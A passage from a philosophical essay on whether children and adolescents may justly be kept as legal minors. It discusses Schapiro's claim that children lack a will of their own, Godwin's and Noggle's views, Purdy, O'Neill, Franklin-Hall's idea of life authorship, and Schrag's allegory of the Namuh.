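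Online, though, a birthday is harder to check than in a shop. Platforms have to estimate users' ages from what they declare, how they behave or what their faces look like, and they can't accept only government identity documents. A face scan can easily mistake a 15-year-old for a 17-year-old. So the rule can get people's ages wrong as well as their maturity.

In January 2026, the Australian authorities said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. The regulator acknowledged that some under-16s still had accounts. The total shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children use social media less, because one child can have several accounts, and children can open new ones with a false age or watch many videos without logging in. It also doesn't measure whether the children who use social media less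 are happier or sleep better.

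## Do children lack a will of their own, or only good judgement?

Competence tests and advisers are remedies for poor judgement. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) that children have a lesser status because they cannot yet make choices that are their own, whether good or bad, and not because they judge poorly. If she is right, a parent who overrules a small child does not override the child's will, because the child has no settled will yet. Philosophers since Aristotle have described children as unfinished adults, and Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, counts Schapiro's view as a recent version of this idea.

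### Bad choices and choices that are not one's own

Schapiro starts from ordinary family life. A father lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas, but if she insists on thin ones on a cold night and he can't persuade her, he makes her wear something warmer. If he did the same to his wife, she would complain that he was treating her like a child. He also blames his children less. When his six-year-old draws on his desk with a marker pen, he may make her apologise and help clean it, but he feels disappointed in her and doesn't resent her as he might an adult, even if she knew better and could have stopped herself. A good justification for treating children differently should therefore explain why they get less blame as well as less freedom.

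The usual justification for paternalism toward children is that they reason badly, which Schapiro calls the proficiency argument. It may satisfy people who judge a practice only by its results, but it doesn't refute Cohen, who agreed that children choose less well than adults and concluded only that adults should offer them help. Cohen thought good decision-makers may not force help on bad ones, just as sighted people may not force help on blind people. Many people keep the double standard for adults and children that he complained of, and Schapiro doubts that it is coherent.

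Schapiro explains her alternative, the attributability argument, through the case of a friend with severe depression who decides during an episode to quit a job she normally enjoys. If you can't talk her out of it, you might pretend to drive her to work and instead take her somewhere that usually makes her feel better. Schapiro thinks that even a strict opponent of paternalism could accept something like this, but only because the illness has taken over the friend's thinking, so the decision is not her own. The fact that quitting would be a mistake is not enough, since healthy people make mistakes about their jobs too. Schapiro describes the friend as no longer herself and a child as not yet herself.

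Schapiro distinguishes producing an action from authoring it. To produce an action is to cause it, and to author it is to claim it as one's own and answer to other people for it. A manager who takes responsibility for an employee's mistake authors something she did not produce. Schapiro thinks young children produce actions without authoring them.

### Childhood as a predicament

Her account of what children lack comes from Immanuel Kant. Animals act on instinct, but human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. They then need some principle for answering. Suppose a four-year-old has promised her brother a turn on the bicycle and also wants to keep riding. She may feel drawn to do both, but if she has no settled way of ranking them, she will do whichever she wants more at that moment.

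In an earlier article, *What Is a Child?* (1999), Schapiro compared childhood to Kant's state of nature, in which people need laws about property and justice but have no government to make them, and must form one without a government's help. A child likewise has to form a will without already having one to guide the process, which is why Schapiro calls childhood a predicament. According to PLATO's *What Is a Child*, a commentary from an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, she thinks adults have escaped it because they have a "plan of life". This is a basic structure that relates the pursuit of their own desires to living with others on acceptable terms, though it need not answer every practical question.

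Play is one way out of the predicament, because it lets children try out selves. For example, a girl playing shopkeeper has to keep to her prices and deal with difficult customers, so she practises acting as a particular person. Schapiro thinks adolescents do something similar when they attach themselves intensely but provisionally to friends, celebrities or political movements.

Schapiro's view still limits what adults may do with children in the meantime. She admits that rule by adults is no better in itself than rule by instinct, since neither is self-government. Adults have to make it better by protecting children's interests and helping them learn to govern themselves. As far as possible, they should also present their rules as matters of principle, so that the child sees what acting on a principle is like. A kind parent who keeps a child dependent fails this test, as do the helpers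 Holt distrusted. But Schapiro offers no protection against such a parent comparable to Holt's right to leave.

### A status and a presumption

An argument from poor judgement supports only a presumption that a child will choose badly, which evidence can defeat. If a nine-year-old understands her operation and makes a sensible choice, adults no longer have that reason to overrule her, at least for that decision. On Schapiro's view, her good choice changes much less, because she still lacks a will of her own. That lack affects everything she does, including the things adults might blame her for. Schapiro can therefore defend a general status for children, which the argument from poor judgement can't.

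One objection is that we decide whether a teenager may drive by asking whether he is likely to crash, not whether a crash would really be his own act. Schapiro replies that we ask this only because adults are already entitled to decide which freedoms children get. Men once had the power to decide which rights women had, but they were never entitled to it. She thinks skill and judgement are good reasons to give a child one freedom before another, but that they cannot explain why adults are entitled to decide.

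With this reply she revised her 1999 view that children gain authority over one area of life at a time. Cormier and Rossi (2022), in *Being a Child*, test the earlier view on Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who announced at 13 that she would sail around the world alone. After a long legal battle, she convinced a court that she had the skills and was competent to decide, and she set off shortly before she turned 15. The 1999 view implies that she was an adult, at least when it came to sailing. Cormier and Rossi find it more natural to call her a teenager who could make her own decisions. They also doubt that a general ability to decide could apply to sailing but not to, say, medical care, since adults who know little about medicine still control their own treatment.

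The revision avoids dividing Dekker into an adult sailor and a child patient, but it makes another problem worse. Adults have a general authority over people who have not yet formed a will, and it isn't clear what authority they have over a 14-year-old who has. A state that treats everyone under 18 as a minor must either find another reason for including the 14-year-old or presume from her age that she has no will. Schapiro's argument therefore still needs age as a proxy, but now as a proxy for having a will. The presumption is nearly always right about three-year-olds, but how often it is right about older children depends on how much having a will requires.

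### Noggle's stable values

In *Special Agents*, Robert Noggle notes that many adolescents reason better than some adults, yet most people think parents still have authority over these adolescents. He concludes that reasoning can't be the only difference between children and adults, and that the more important difference is that a child's personality is still forming. He argues that to take part in the moral community in their own right, people must be able to act for moral reasons without a direct reward, see their future selves as themselves and plan for them, and have a fairly stable set of values to guide them.

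Young children's goals change so much that nobody can tell which ones will last. Adults' goals usually change more slowly, and adults remember desperately wanting things they later stopped caring about, so they have a reason to keep their options open. Noggle thinks parents should supply this foresight for the child and take responsibility for the child's commitments to other people. Parents may also pass on their own values, because nobody can choose values without having some to start from, but they may not make the child unable to question those values. As children grow older, parents should stop deciding for them and only veto disastrous choices.

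Many adults neglect their future too. Noggle answers that an adult who spends his pension money on holidays chooses to treat his future self as a stranger, whereas a child's future self really is a stranger. This convincingly distinguishes a typical spendthrift from a six-year-old, but some adults with addictions or chaotic lives seem no more able to identify with their future selves than a ten-year-old is. Noggle would have to say either that they are in the child's position or that an earlier choice put them where they are, and the latter will not always be true.

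### Three people

A four-year-old who refuses a vaccination because she hates needles has a strong preference, but it is hard to see it as her considered view of how much pain is worth bearing for her health. Four-year-olds do have some foresight. In a study by Atance and Meltzoff that Godwin cites, 91% of the four-year-olds correctly picked what they would need in an imagined future situation. But knowing what to pack for a trip is much easier than caring about one's health at 30. PLATO's author, who does philosophy with children, finds them often clear and consistent about how they choose between their desires, so childhood in Schapiro's sense may end earlier than she suggests. Still, both Schapiro's argument and Noggle's apply well to four-year-olds.

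Suppose a 15-year-old stopped eating meat three years ago because she thinks killing animals is wrong. Her friends tease her, but she can explain what would change her mind, and she is saving money to train as a vet. She ranks her desires by a principle, plans years ahead and does what she thinks is right without a reward. By Noggle's criteria she is a moral agent, and by any reasonable reading of Schapiro's, her diet is her own choice.

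Schapiro might say that the girl, like other adolescents, is still in search of herself. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, replies that the same is true of many people in their twenties and some technology executives in their forties, and nobody thinks they need guardians. The girl may well eat steak at 25, but that would not show that she had no will at 15. Godwin cites a survey in which about half of Americans had changed their religion, more of them as adults than as minors.

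The unreflective adult is a man of 40 who has worked at the same garage since he left school. He keeps his promises and pays his rent. He votes as his father did, smokes because his friends smoke, and has never asked himself whether he wants to live this way. If being the author of one's actions requires thinking about one's principles and endorsing them, he is less of an adult than the girl. He does better by Noggle's criteria, because his values are stable and it doesn't matter that he inherited them.

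Kant is harsher on people like him. In a passage quoted in the talk *There are no adults*, he blames "laziness and cowardice" for the fact that so many people gladly remain minors all their lives. But this is a criticism of people who have an ability and don't use it, and nobody would criticise a four-year-old this way. Schapiro could therefore say that the man's life is his own because he could reflect on it, even though he doesn't. The girl, however, already reflects on hers. If an unused ability is enough to protect him from paternalism, it is hard to see why one she regularly uses isn't enough to protect her.

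### Godwin's objection

Godwin makes this a general objection. Most people believe that whether paternalism is justified can depend simply on whether the person is a child, and they explain this by saying that children lack certain abilities. But then the missing ability is the reason for interfering, and it should be just as good a reason when an adult lacks it.

She imagines two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, whose diets put them at the same risk of illness. Mild coercion would get all four to eat better. An educational web page would be enough for Betsy and Dorothy, who have more self-control, but would have no effect on Abby and Cathy. If ability determines whether coercion is justified, coercing Betsy or Dorothy would be wrong, and if it is right to coerce Cathy, it is right to coerce Abby. Many people would coerce one or both of the children and neither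 of the adults, so ability can't be their reason. Her two patients with infected feet, one aged 12 and the other 42, raise the same problem because they made the same choice. The adult may be better at managing a mortgage, but that skill is irrelevant to a decision about his foot.

One reply is that age is a convenient proxy for good judgement. Godwin answers that doctors and officials often know far more about a person than their age, and that people object to controlling what an adult eats even when they know for certain that he can't stick to a diet. Another reply is that parents have a special duty to look after their children. But this duty normally ends when the child grows up, and we need to know why if some adults are no better at looking after themselves than they were as children.

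A third reply is that differences in ability stop mattering once people pass some minimum. Godwin asks why that minimum should be the level of an average adult. If better average abilities were enough to give one group authority over another, any group that did better than ordinary adults could claim authority over them. This is a serious problem for the proficiency argument, because its defenders need an independent justification for the minimum and cannot rely on a comparison between groups.

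Schapiro tries to provide a standard that separates children from adults, since having a will is not just a matter of choosing better than somebody else. Godwin objects that every version of this standard fails. If people must be completely free of instinct to have a will, no adult qualifies, because adults make many decisions automatically or by what feels right. If they need only some ordering of their impulses, nearly everyone but the youngest children qualifies. A standard in between is likely to be too vague to apply.

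Her evidence for the first half includes a 20-year study by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his colleagues, who sorted people's moral reasoning into stages. They dropped the highest stage, which involved universal ethical principles, because no subject reached it. By the age of 36, only 62% reasoned at the fourth stage, which stresses fixed rules, and fewer than 10% ever reached the fifth. This is good evidence that few adults reason as Kant recommended, but not that few have wills of their own. The man at the garage might be dependably honest even if the only reason he gave an interviewer was that stealing is against the law.

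Godwin also says that Schapiro began with the way adults feel entitled to treat children and then worked out what children would have to be like for that treatment to make sense. Schapiro confirmed to her that this was intended. This method is a reasonable way to find out what a practice assumes, but somebody still has to check whether the children it applies to are like that.

Godwin accepts some paternalism. She would take a gun from an adult about to kill himself on impulse, since most people who plan suicide change their minds. But she argues that much of what adults hate about paternalism is the humiliation of being overridden, and children feel that too. A parent who can persuade a child to put on warm pyjamas has a reason to try that first, even if force would be quicker.

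### Replies open to Schapiro

Schapiro could say that she is justifying a general practice, not each act of interference. Her example is a teacher who has the final say over what a class of adults reads, even when a student has a better idea. So one 12-year-old with an infected foot would not refute her justification. But the students agreed to join the class, and Schapiro accepts that children never agreed to be children. Without their consent, the practice needs a justification that applies to all the people it covers, or at least nearly all.

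She could also accept some arbitrary line-drawing in borderline cases, as she did in 1999 when she treated "child" as a moral concept. That is a good answer for a few unusual 11-year-olds, but not if most 15-year-olds have wills as settled as the average adult's.

A more interesting reply uses her distinction between producing an action and authoring it. Authoring an action is partly a matter of one's standing with other people. The man at the garage signs contracts, and when he breaks one he accepts that others may blame him. He takes part in holding people responsible, however little he thinks about it, and a four-year-old doesn't. This explains why he can count as an adult without being a philosopher. But who has this standing depends largely on the law. If the 15-year-old is ready to sign a lease and take the blame for missing the rent, adults can't justify refusing her by pointing out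 that nobody currently holds 15-year-olds to their leases.

Her best option is to set the standard low. A person would have a will of their own once they had a few lasting commitments that they could act on despite passing impulses and answer for afterwards. The man would pass and the four-year-old would fail, so Godwin's complaint that the standard excludes nearly all adults would no longer apply. Some adults with severe dementia or brain damage would fail too, but Schapiro already accepts that an adult's condition can sometimes justify interference. The drawback is that the reflective 15-year-old would also pass.

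Schroeder would drop the idea of a special status. His four-year-old son can choose a toy, but when he is jealous he wants whichever toy his sister has. At those times the boy has a will but isn't acting on it, so his father can steer him towards another toy without overriding it. Schroeder thinks parents can do this because they have a lasting commitment to the child and help to shape the person the child becomes. This explains why a stranger may not do the same, which Schapiro has to explain separately. But a legislature has no such relationship with each child, so his view does little to justify an age of majority.

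### How far up the argument reaches

Schapiro does not claim to settle the case of adolescents. She wants to clarify the basic division between children and adults first, and hopes this will help with finer ones later. Under the low standard, her argument is strong for toddlers and children in the first years of school, weakens over the following years, and fails for most people by about 15. These ages are rough, because no study has measured when people acquire a will in her sense.

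Noggle's argument might also apply to teenagers, because psychologists have found that concern for the future is still growing in the early twenties. But if he required that concern to be fully mature, parents would have a veto over 20-year-olds, and if he required only enough to plan a few years ahead, most 15-year-olds would have it.

The evidence that adolescents lose control under pressure does not support Schapiro's view either. A 15-year-old who gets into a drunk friend's car and is ashamed of it the next morning has gone against her own principles, so she must have some. Adults do the same when they drink too much at a party. An argument for keeping her under adult authority until 18 has to accept that her choices are her own, and Franklin-Hall looks for one in the fact that she is at the beginning of her life.

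## Can a temporary loss of rights be fair to someone already competent?

Laura Purdy, Onora O'Neill and Franklin-Hall defend adult authority over the young in ways that could apply even to a 16-year-old whose choices are competent and her own. Purdy appeals to the adult the teenager will become, O'Neill to the fact that childhood ends, and Franklin-Hall to the place of adolescence in a whole life. If any of them is right, a 16-year-old may have to obey her parents even if she reasons as well as they do.

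### Learning self-control

Purdy's *In Their Best Interest?* (1992) argues against equal rights for children. She thinks most children are worse than most adults at working out how to reach their goals, but part of her argument doesn't depend on this. Adults need prudence, self-control and concern for others to live well together, and she thinks children acquire these traits only if adults set limits for them. A 12-year-old might spend her money sensibly now and still be worse off at 30 because she grew up without those limits.

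The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the central premise here is empirical. Purdy assumes that children need control and discipline as well as care to grow into capable adults. Her 1988 reply to Firestone, *Does Women's Liberation Imply Children's Liberation?*, cites developmental psychologists as evidence, including Diana Baumrind. In 1967 Baumrind found that the most self-reliant and self-controlled preschool children tended to have warm parents who explained their rules and enforced them firmly. Children whose parents made few demands tended to have the least self-control.

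This is some evidence that small children benefit from firm rules, though it may also be easier to be patient with a calm child. It is much weaker evidence about adolescents. To justify an age of majority of 18, Purdy would have to show that firm direction still builds character at 16 and 17, and that it works only when the law backs it. A father can insist that his daughter do her homework even if she has a legal right to sign a lease.

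Purdy also conceded in the 1988 article that many children had little protection and no setting in which they could learn prudence or morality. She thought equal rights would make this worse. But a child whose upbringing does not improve her character gets no benefit in return for her lost liberty.

In *Circumscribed Autonomy* (1998), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette describes such a child, Sue, who is 12, emotionally limited, and lives with abusive parents. Adults might refuse to let her leave her parents because she cannot make an informed choice. But her parents are almost certainly the reason she can't, so staying with them won't prepare her for adulthood, and leaving gives her the best chance of becoming ready for it. Anyone who shares Purdy's concern for what children become therefore has a reason to let Sue go. A law that freed her might also let children leave good homes, but LaFollette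 doubts that many would try, and he would let courts overrule clearly imprudent choices.

He also thinks that children learn to run their own lives partly by making some decisions themselves. Purdy agrees more than one might expect. In a passage that the philosopher Matthew Lipman quotes in *A Commentary on Laura Purdy's In Their Best Interest?*, she recommends "supervised practice in making decisions", starting with small matters and moving on to bigger ones. She wants compulsory schools to provide much of this moral training, with an emphasis on critical thinking. Lipman thought her far too confident, because he believed that an ordinary critical thinking course has almost no effect on prejudice. If he is right, schools may not provide the benefit that is supposed to justify compulsory attendance.

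Gradual practice is still the best part of Purdy's proposal, but it fits poorly with a single birthday as the age of majority. Under a gradual system, a 17-year-old would already be making nearly all her own decisions.

Purdy also needs to explain why the training must end at some age even if it hasn't worked. Firm direction might improve a reckless 27-year-old too, but most people would still say that he should run his own life.

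### A stage that people leave

O'Neill's 1988 argument starts from the difference between childhood, which ends, and the lasting oppression of a race or sex. People in power also tend to gain from keeping an oppressed group dependent, whereas most parents want their children to eventually manage without them. Holt was right that some parents cling to a dependent child, but they are failing at a task other adults expect them to complete.

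O'Neill's argument combines two claims, that everybody leaves childhood and that adults have a duty to help children leave it. The first claim can't justify much by itself. Older boys at some English boarding schools used to make younger boys run errands for them, and beat the ones who did it badly. This was cruel even though every younger boy who stayed long enough became an older boy.

The second claim is more useful, because it limits what adults may do to children in the meantime. It also fits O'Neill's view that we should think about what adults owe children before we think about children's rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she distinguishes perfect obligations, which specify what we owe and to whom, from imperfect ones, which leave some of this open. The duty not to maltreat any child is perfect, and so is a parent's duty to care for their own child. The duty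 to show children kindness and concern is imperfect, because nobody can care for every child. In her view only perfect obligations come with matching rights, so someone who thinks only about rights will miss much of what makes a child's life go well. The philosopher C.A.J. Coady replied that kindness to children is a basic duty, not an optional extra, and asked why children could not claim it as a right.

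The disagreement matters to a competent minor because, if adults have a duty to help her grow up but she has no right to insist on it, she has no remedy when they take too long. An age of majority partly solves this problem, because she gains her freedom on her eighteenth birthday whether or not anyone thinks she is ready.

But O'Neill's argument does not justify making her wait until that birthday. If adults have a duty to help her out of childhood and she is ready at 16, the obvious way to fulfill it is to let her out then. O'Neill gives a good reason to think that being a minor need not be a form of oppression, but this does not show that a competent person should remain one.

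### The Dilemma of Liberal Education

Franklin-Hall concedes more to the liberationists than Purdy or O'Neill does. He accepts that most people are minimally competent to run their own lives by middle adolescence, but still thinks adults may overrule them. His argument starts from what he calls the Dilemma of Liberal Education, a conflict between two liberal beliefs.

Liberals believe that nearly all adults should be free to run their own lives, so the standard of competence for this freedom has to be low. They also want education to give children more than the bare ability to stay out of an institution. Parents and teachers try to teach self-discipline, the skills for a wide choice of jobs, tolerance, and the habit of questioning what one grew up believing. This takes years longer than reaching the minimum, and much of it probably can't begin until then.

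Liberals seem to face a choice when a pupil of about 15 decides to leave school. They can respect her decision or keep teaching her against her will, which they would not do to an adult who was no more competent.

One common reply is that making her stay protects her future freedom. Franklin-Hall answers with Feinberg's point that nobody may force an adult to keep her options open when that conflicts with what she wants now. If a 15-year-old is as competent as that adult, the same principle should protect her.

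A liberationist could accept this and say that schools should offer education without forcing it on anyone. Franklin-Hall replies that people often can't see the value of what they are learning until they have half learned it. For example, a boy who hates algebra at 14 may be glad of it at 19. That is plausible, but Franklin-Hall gives little other evidence that compulsion is worthwhile. He appeals to the accumulated wisdom of existing practice, which is what liberationists dispute. Like Purdy, he needs evidence that compulsion gives adolescents something that encouragement and good teaching wouldn't.

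### Authority over a choice and authority over a life

Franklin-Hall tries to escape the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. Local autonomy concerns single choices about what to do now, while global autonomy concerns how to live. He calls authority over the latter "life authorship". It covers the main structure of a life, such as whether to marry, have children or take up a particular occupation, and its manner, such as which faith or principles to follow and how much risk to take.

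A person can have life authorship without much autonomy in everyday choices, or the reverse. Franklin-Hall imagines a man with a successful career and family who is addicted to caffeine and constantly falls for advertisements. Many of his small choices are not very autonomous, but his life is still his own. Conversely, a woman might choose her own clothes, meals and books every day but have little authority over her life, because her family decides whom she marries and whether she works. Franklin-Hall thinks the women's movement is a good example of a demand for life authorship, because women wanted the same power as men over the roles that shaped their lives.

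Life authorship is a right, so a person who drifts through life does nothing wrong. But society has to provide the education and opportunities that would let them do otherwise. Franklin-Hall says the options must be adequate, meaning that people can pursue different combinations of things that most cultures value, such as knowledge, close relationships, creative work and raising children. They don't need every possible option.

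Franklin-Hall then argues that a restriction can affect people very differently at different stages of life. Suppose a law made a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same abilities spend two years in school. The 40-year-old might lose his job and home and have less time for his children. The 16-year-old would start her adult life two years later, with more choices ahead of her. He had already argued in his dissertation, *Origins and Departures* (Hall 2011, under his earlier surname), that educational paternalism blocks people's plans less at the beginning of life than in the middle.

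This would explain why many parents think they can be stricter with a son of 16 than with a daughter of 22, even when they admit that he is more mature. Franklin-Hall thinks they are right. He also thinks that an adult with the reasoning of a typical 13-year-old should not have a 13-year-old's status, because the adult is already in the middle of his life and other people should help him direct it himself as far as he can.

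Life authorship alone doesn't answer the complaint that adults are still overriding a competent person's choices. Franklin-Hall replies that whether two people treat each other as equals depends on their wider relationship, so one act can't settle it. A wife might hide her husband's cigarettes without insulting him, if each otherwise respects the other's right to decide. Similarly, he thinks, an adolescent can accept rules without seeing them as a judgement that she is inferior, because she and everybody else know she will soon be in charge. He says that adolescents may resent such limits but don't usually find them demeaning. That is probably true of a reasonable curfew, but Godwin had good grounds for saying that young people can feel humiliated when adults override them.

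The limits have to meet several conditions:

- Adults sincerely intend them for the young person's good and can reasonably expect them to do her good.
- Everyone knows that she will gain full authority over her life as a matter of course in a few years.
- They don't interrupt a life that she has already begun to direct.
- They leave her an adequate range of options when she becomes an adult.

Gheaus, in *Children's human rights*, gives a different reason why being at the beginning of life matters. She imagines people who come into existence with adult bodies and full powers of reasoning but no knowledge of the world. She thinks others should protect them from their own uninformed decisions while they learn. This is a good reason to be careful with newcomers, but it weakens as they gain experience. Franklin-Hall needs a reason that still applies to a 17-year-old who knows as much as many adults.

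### A choice that cannot wait

Delay does little harm if the young person can make the same choice later, but some choices can't wait until 18. A pregnant 15-year-old can't put off a decision about abortion for three years, and a gymnast who stops training at 15 may never catch up. Franklin-Hall raises this problem himself and begins with cases that other principles settle. If an adolescent would do best by making her own decision, paternalism has no basis. If her plans need other people's time or money, fairness limits what they have to give her. And anyone old enough to have moral or religious convictions has a right not to be made to violate them, so nobody may force an abortion on a girl who believes abortion is wrong.

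For the remaining cases, he asks whether the restriction would leave the teenager an adequate range of options as an adult. He tentatively concludes that it would be wrong to force a teenager to continue a pregnancy, but that adults may stop a teenager from imprudently leaving school to become an athlete or musician.

Suppose a 15-year-old wants an abortion and her parents refuse to allow it because they believe motherhood would make her more responsible. Their authority will end in three years, but she will still have a child. Franklin-Hall defends minority as a way of putting off adult commitments until the young person can choose them, and these parents would be using it to impose one of the biggest commitments there is. His theory gives a stronger objection to their refusal than the number of options she would have left. Opposing the abortion for the sake of the fetus isn't paternalistic,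 and that reason would apply equally to a woman of 30, so it can't justify treating the girl as a minor.

The reverse case is harder for Franklin-Hall. Suppose the girl has no moral objection to abortion but wants to have the baby, and her parents are sure that she will regret it. After an abortion she could still have children later and do nearly everything else an adult might want, so her options would be adequate. If only life authorship mattered, her parents could insist on the abortion. Almost everyone would find this appalling. Franklin-Hall could say that a forced abortion would hardly ever do a girl good, but then her protection would depend on that prediction. It is better to say that she has a right to decide what other people do to her body, however much of her life is still to come. So life authorship can't be all that adults owe a competent minor.

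If the gymnast's parents make her give up serious training, she loses that career for good, even though her loss of rights is temporary. Nobody would accept this treatment of an adult. A government that closed a woman's bakery could not defend itself by saying that she was still free to become a nurse. Franklin-Hall would say that the baker has built her life around her business and the gymnast hasn't yet built hers. But a 15-year-old who has trained for ten years and moved to another city to be near her coach has already built much of her life around gymnastics. By his own conditions, her parents would need a much stronger reason to stop her than the parents of a girl who took up the sport last spring would need.

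### A competent person who dies at 17

Franklin-Hall would treat a minimally competent adolescent as an adult sooner if she were known to have a very short life expectancy. A 15-year-old with two years to live may want to travel instead of studying for exams. She is not at the beginning of her life, and there is little point in making her prepare for a career she will never have.

An unexpected death is a harder case. Suppose a girl who was competent at 14 dies in a car crash a month before she turns 18. Her parents had made her stay at school and live at home, and as far as anyone could tell this was wise. Franklin-Hall says that, from the perspective of a complete life, limits on adolescents don't reduce their opportunity for a self-directed life. But they reduced hers, because they covered every year in which she could have directed her life. Gheaus similarly argues that, because some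 children never grow up, the only human rights that everyone gets to hold are those of children.

The best reply is to think of legal minority as a gamble that adults take on young people's behalf. Suppose that one in every 1,000 competent 15-year-olds will die before 18, and nobody can tell which one. If three more years of education greatly improve the lives of the other 999, it is reasonable to require those years of everybody, even though one will get nothing in return. The parents of the girl who dies do not wrong her, though she loses something important. They treat her with respect because they expect her to take charge of her life and are preparing her for it.

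The reply depends on the odds. If one in five 15-year-olds died before 18, the same schooling would be a much worse gamble and the age of majority should probably be lower. The reply also depends on what childhood is like. Gheaus describes goods that philosophers think are available only to children, or more easily to them, such as feeling carefree and having a sense that time is limitless. Someone who dies at 17 after a happy childhood has had these goods, but someone who dies at 17 after spending every free hour preparing for adulthood has missed both them and adulthood. Adults who make young people wait for their rights therefore have a further reason to give them a good childhood.

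### Waiting until 25 or 40

Franklin-Hall thinks the age of majority is largely conventional. He thinks a society should choose whichever age best helps its young people join the adult world, so one whose economy needs highly educated workers may reasonably set it later. He does not want brain scans to settle the question. They show the brain still maturing into the mid-twenties, but nobody proposes judging old people's competence by scans instead of behaviour.

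Suppose a government raised the age of majority to 25, but only for children now under ten, so that nobody lost rights they already had. Suppose it also had good evidence that the extra education would benefit most of them. Everyone would know when the limits ended, and 25-year-olds would still have plenty of options. The limits would also interrupt few marriages, tenancies or full-time jobs, because the same law would stop people under 25 from starting them.

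This makes the condition about interruption look too easy to meet, since a government can meet it by preventing people from starting a life of their own. Seventeen-year-olds today may have few adult commitments for the same reason. Franklin-Hall notices this effect and considers it an advantage, because adolescents get time to try out different futures before they have to commit to one. That is a benefit, but many students in their twenties have it without being minors.

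An age of majority of 40 would plainly be too late. Someone who came of age at 40 and died at 80 would have 40 years of adult life, the same as someone who came of age at 18 and died at 58, and we wouldn't say that the second person had been denied a life of her own. So the problem can't only be how many adult years are left. Franklin-Hall says that people also need time to decide in what order to do things, and that minority must not leave only a short period for starting a family. He adds that the longer minority lasts after puberty, the harder it is to stop minors from taking on adult responsibilities anyway. By 40 most people would have fallen in love, and many would have had children they were not legally trusted to raise.

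These limits come from facts about human bodies, and Franklin-Hall accepts that they could change. He thinks minority might well last 100 or 200 years for a race of Methuselahs, people who lived for many centuries. That is no larger a share of life than ours, since 200 years is about 21% of the biblical Methuselah's 969 and 18 years is about 23% of a life of 80. But a Methuselah who was competent at 30 and remained a minor until 200 would spend 170 years obeying other people, which is longer than any human has ever lived. She would have plenty of time afterwards to be the author of her life, but those years would still be a terrible loss. Even if global autonomy is more important than local autonomy, as Franklin-Hall says it arguably is, a long enough loss of local autonomy can outweigh the gain in global autonomy.

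Suppose a man of 30 has no job, no partner and no plans. Two years of compulsory classes would interrupt very little, would end on a known date, and might do him a lot of good. Franklin-Hall would still leave him alone, because he thinks anyone past the age of majority with minimal competence has full independence. This suggests that this condition matters more to him than the others. He is also unwilling to be more paternalistic toward old people. They have already had their chance to make a life, but limits in old age don't prepare them for anything.

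Unlike the man of 30, the 16-year-old has never had authority over her life, and her period of limited rights leads to it. She will gain that authority automatically, keep it, and have it early enough to use it. Franklin-Hall's argument depends on this condition. A wife under her husband's legal control could not count on ever having this authority, and a person who came of age at 40 would get it too late. The man of 30 already has it, so taking it away for two years would be a demotion.

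But this condition only explains why limits on a competent 16-year-old need not be an insult. The reason for imposing them must be that they do her good, and Franklin-Hall says his argument doesn't cover young people who would do best making their own decisions, even if only by learning from their mistakes. His argument is a good defence of compulsory schooling, if the schools are good, and perhaps of rules that keep a 16-year-old from taking on large debts. It doesn't justify a voting age of 18, because a 17-year-old can vote without missing school and the voting age isn't meant to benefit her.

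## What happens when a whole class of adults is treated as minors?

The philosopher Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, tells of a Flemish explorer, Sicnarf Garhcs, who discovers a people called the Namuh in the early 1700s. The Namuh are divided into two classes, the Tluda, who are on average strong, intelligent and knowledgeable, and the Dlihc, most of whom are weak, ignorant and slow. The Tluda of each household feed and protect its Dlihc, who must obey them and adopt their religion. The Dlihc may enjoy themselves only within limits that can change from day to day, and the Tluda punish them on flimsy evidence without anything like a trial.

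When Garhcs asks about this, a Tluda explains that the Dlihc cannot choose what is best for themselves, that the occasional pain is a sign of love, and that the Tluda eventually release them. Garhcs has doubts. In two months he sees only one Dlihc released, who looks so much like a Tluda that Garhcs takes him for a freak.

"Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards, "Tluda" is "adult" and "Dlihc" is "child". "Ogtel", their word for released, is "let go", and the explorer is Francis Schrag. Firestone had already compared the oppression of children with that of women, but Schrag wanted readers to condemn the treatment before they knew the victims were children.

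Schrag thought almost every moral philosopher since Kant would condemn the Namuh, and that the promise of release would hardly change the verdict even if the Tluda kept it. He asked whether anyone may force another person to obey for a week, or even a day, for the sake of that person's future happiness. O'Neill later gave much more weight to the fact that childhood ends.

The allegory is partly a trick. Readers who haven't noticed that the names are "child" and "adult" spelled backwards picture the Dlihc as grown people, and they can consistently object to treating grown people this way while making a four-year-old go to bed. But the Tluda are stronger, cleverer and better informed than the Dlihc, and they seem to mean well. If we still object to how they treat the Dlihc, those advantages can't be enough to give one class authority over another.

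### Two assumptions about adults

Schrag used the allegory to bring out what liberal philosophers take for granted. Even the fiercest opponents of paternalism, such as Mill, accept it for children, so a great deal depends on how children differ from adults. Plato and Aristotle thought that people differed greatly and permanently in ability, and they saw nothing unjust in a society that reflected this. Philosophers since Locke and Kant have mostly rejected that view. According to Schrag, they assume instead that

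- no adults differ from one another, in the abilities that matter for paternalism, nearly as much as adults differ from children
- childhood ends at about the traditional age of majority, which he took to be 21.

He saw no reason to assume either claim and doubted that both were true. How plausible the claim about adults is depends on the children's age. Two ordinary adults differ far less from each other than either does from a four-year-old, but they can easily differ more than an average adult and an average 16-year-old do.

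Schrag looked for a difference between children and adults that would justify treating them differently under the law. It had to appear fairly suddenly, affect a person's ability to live without a guardian, and arrive near the usual age of majority. Most children can walk and talk well by six, which is far too early. Puberty comes closer to the right time, but its main effect is to make people harder to push around. The ability to earn a living doesn't meet the test either, since a child model can support herself and many sick adults can't.

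The ability to reason is relevant to who should be treated as a minor, but it grows so gradually that some older adults may be as far ahead of a 21-year-old as the 21-year-old is ahead of a 12-year-old. Schrag asked whether his own psychoanalyst might understand his situation better than he did. Adults are willing to say this about their children but recoil from the idea that it applies to them.

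### The risk for adults

Schrag then tried to justify treating children as minors without claiming a sharp difference between them and adults. On Mill's argument from results, people with little experience do better if others decide for them, and the law can pick a reasonable age at which that stops. This fits the facts about growing up much better, but Schrag worried that it might also apply to adults.

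He imagined a future so complicated that most adults understood their own interests no better than children do now. A few far-sighted people might see that everyone else would bitterly regret, in 20 years, their present choices about diet, natural resources or family size. If future happiness is what justifies restraint, those few could restrain the rest, just as parents keep a reluctant child at school.

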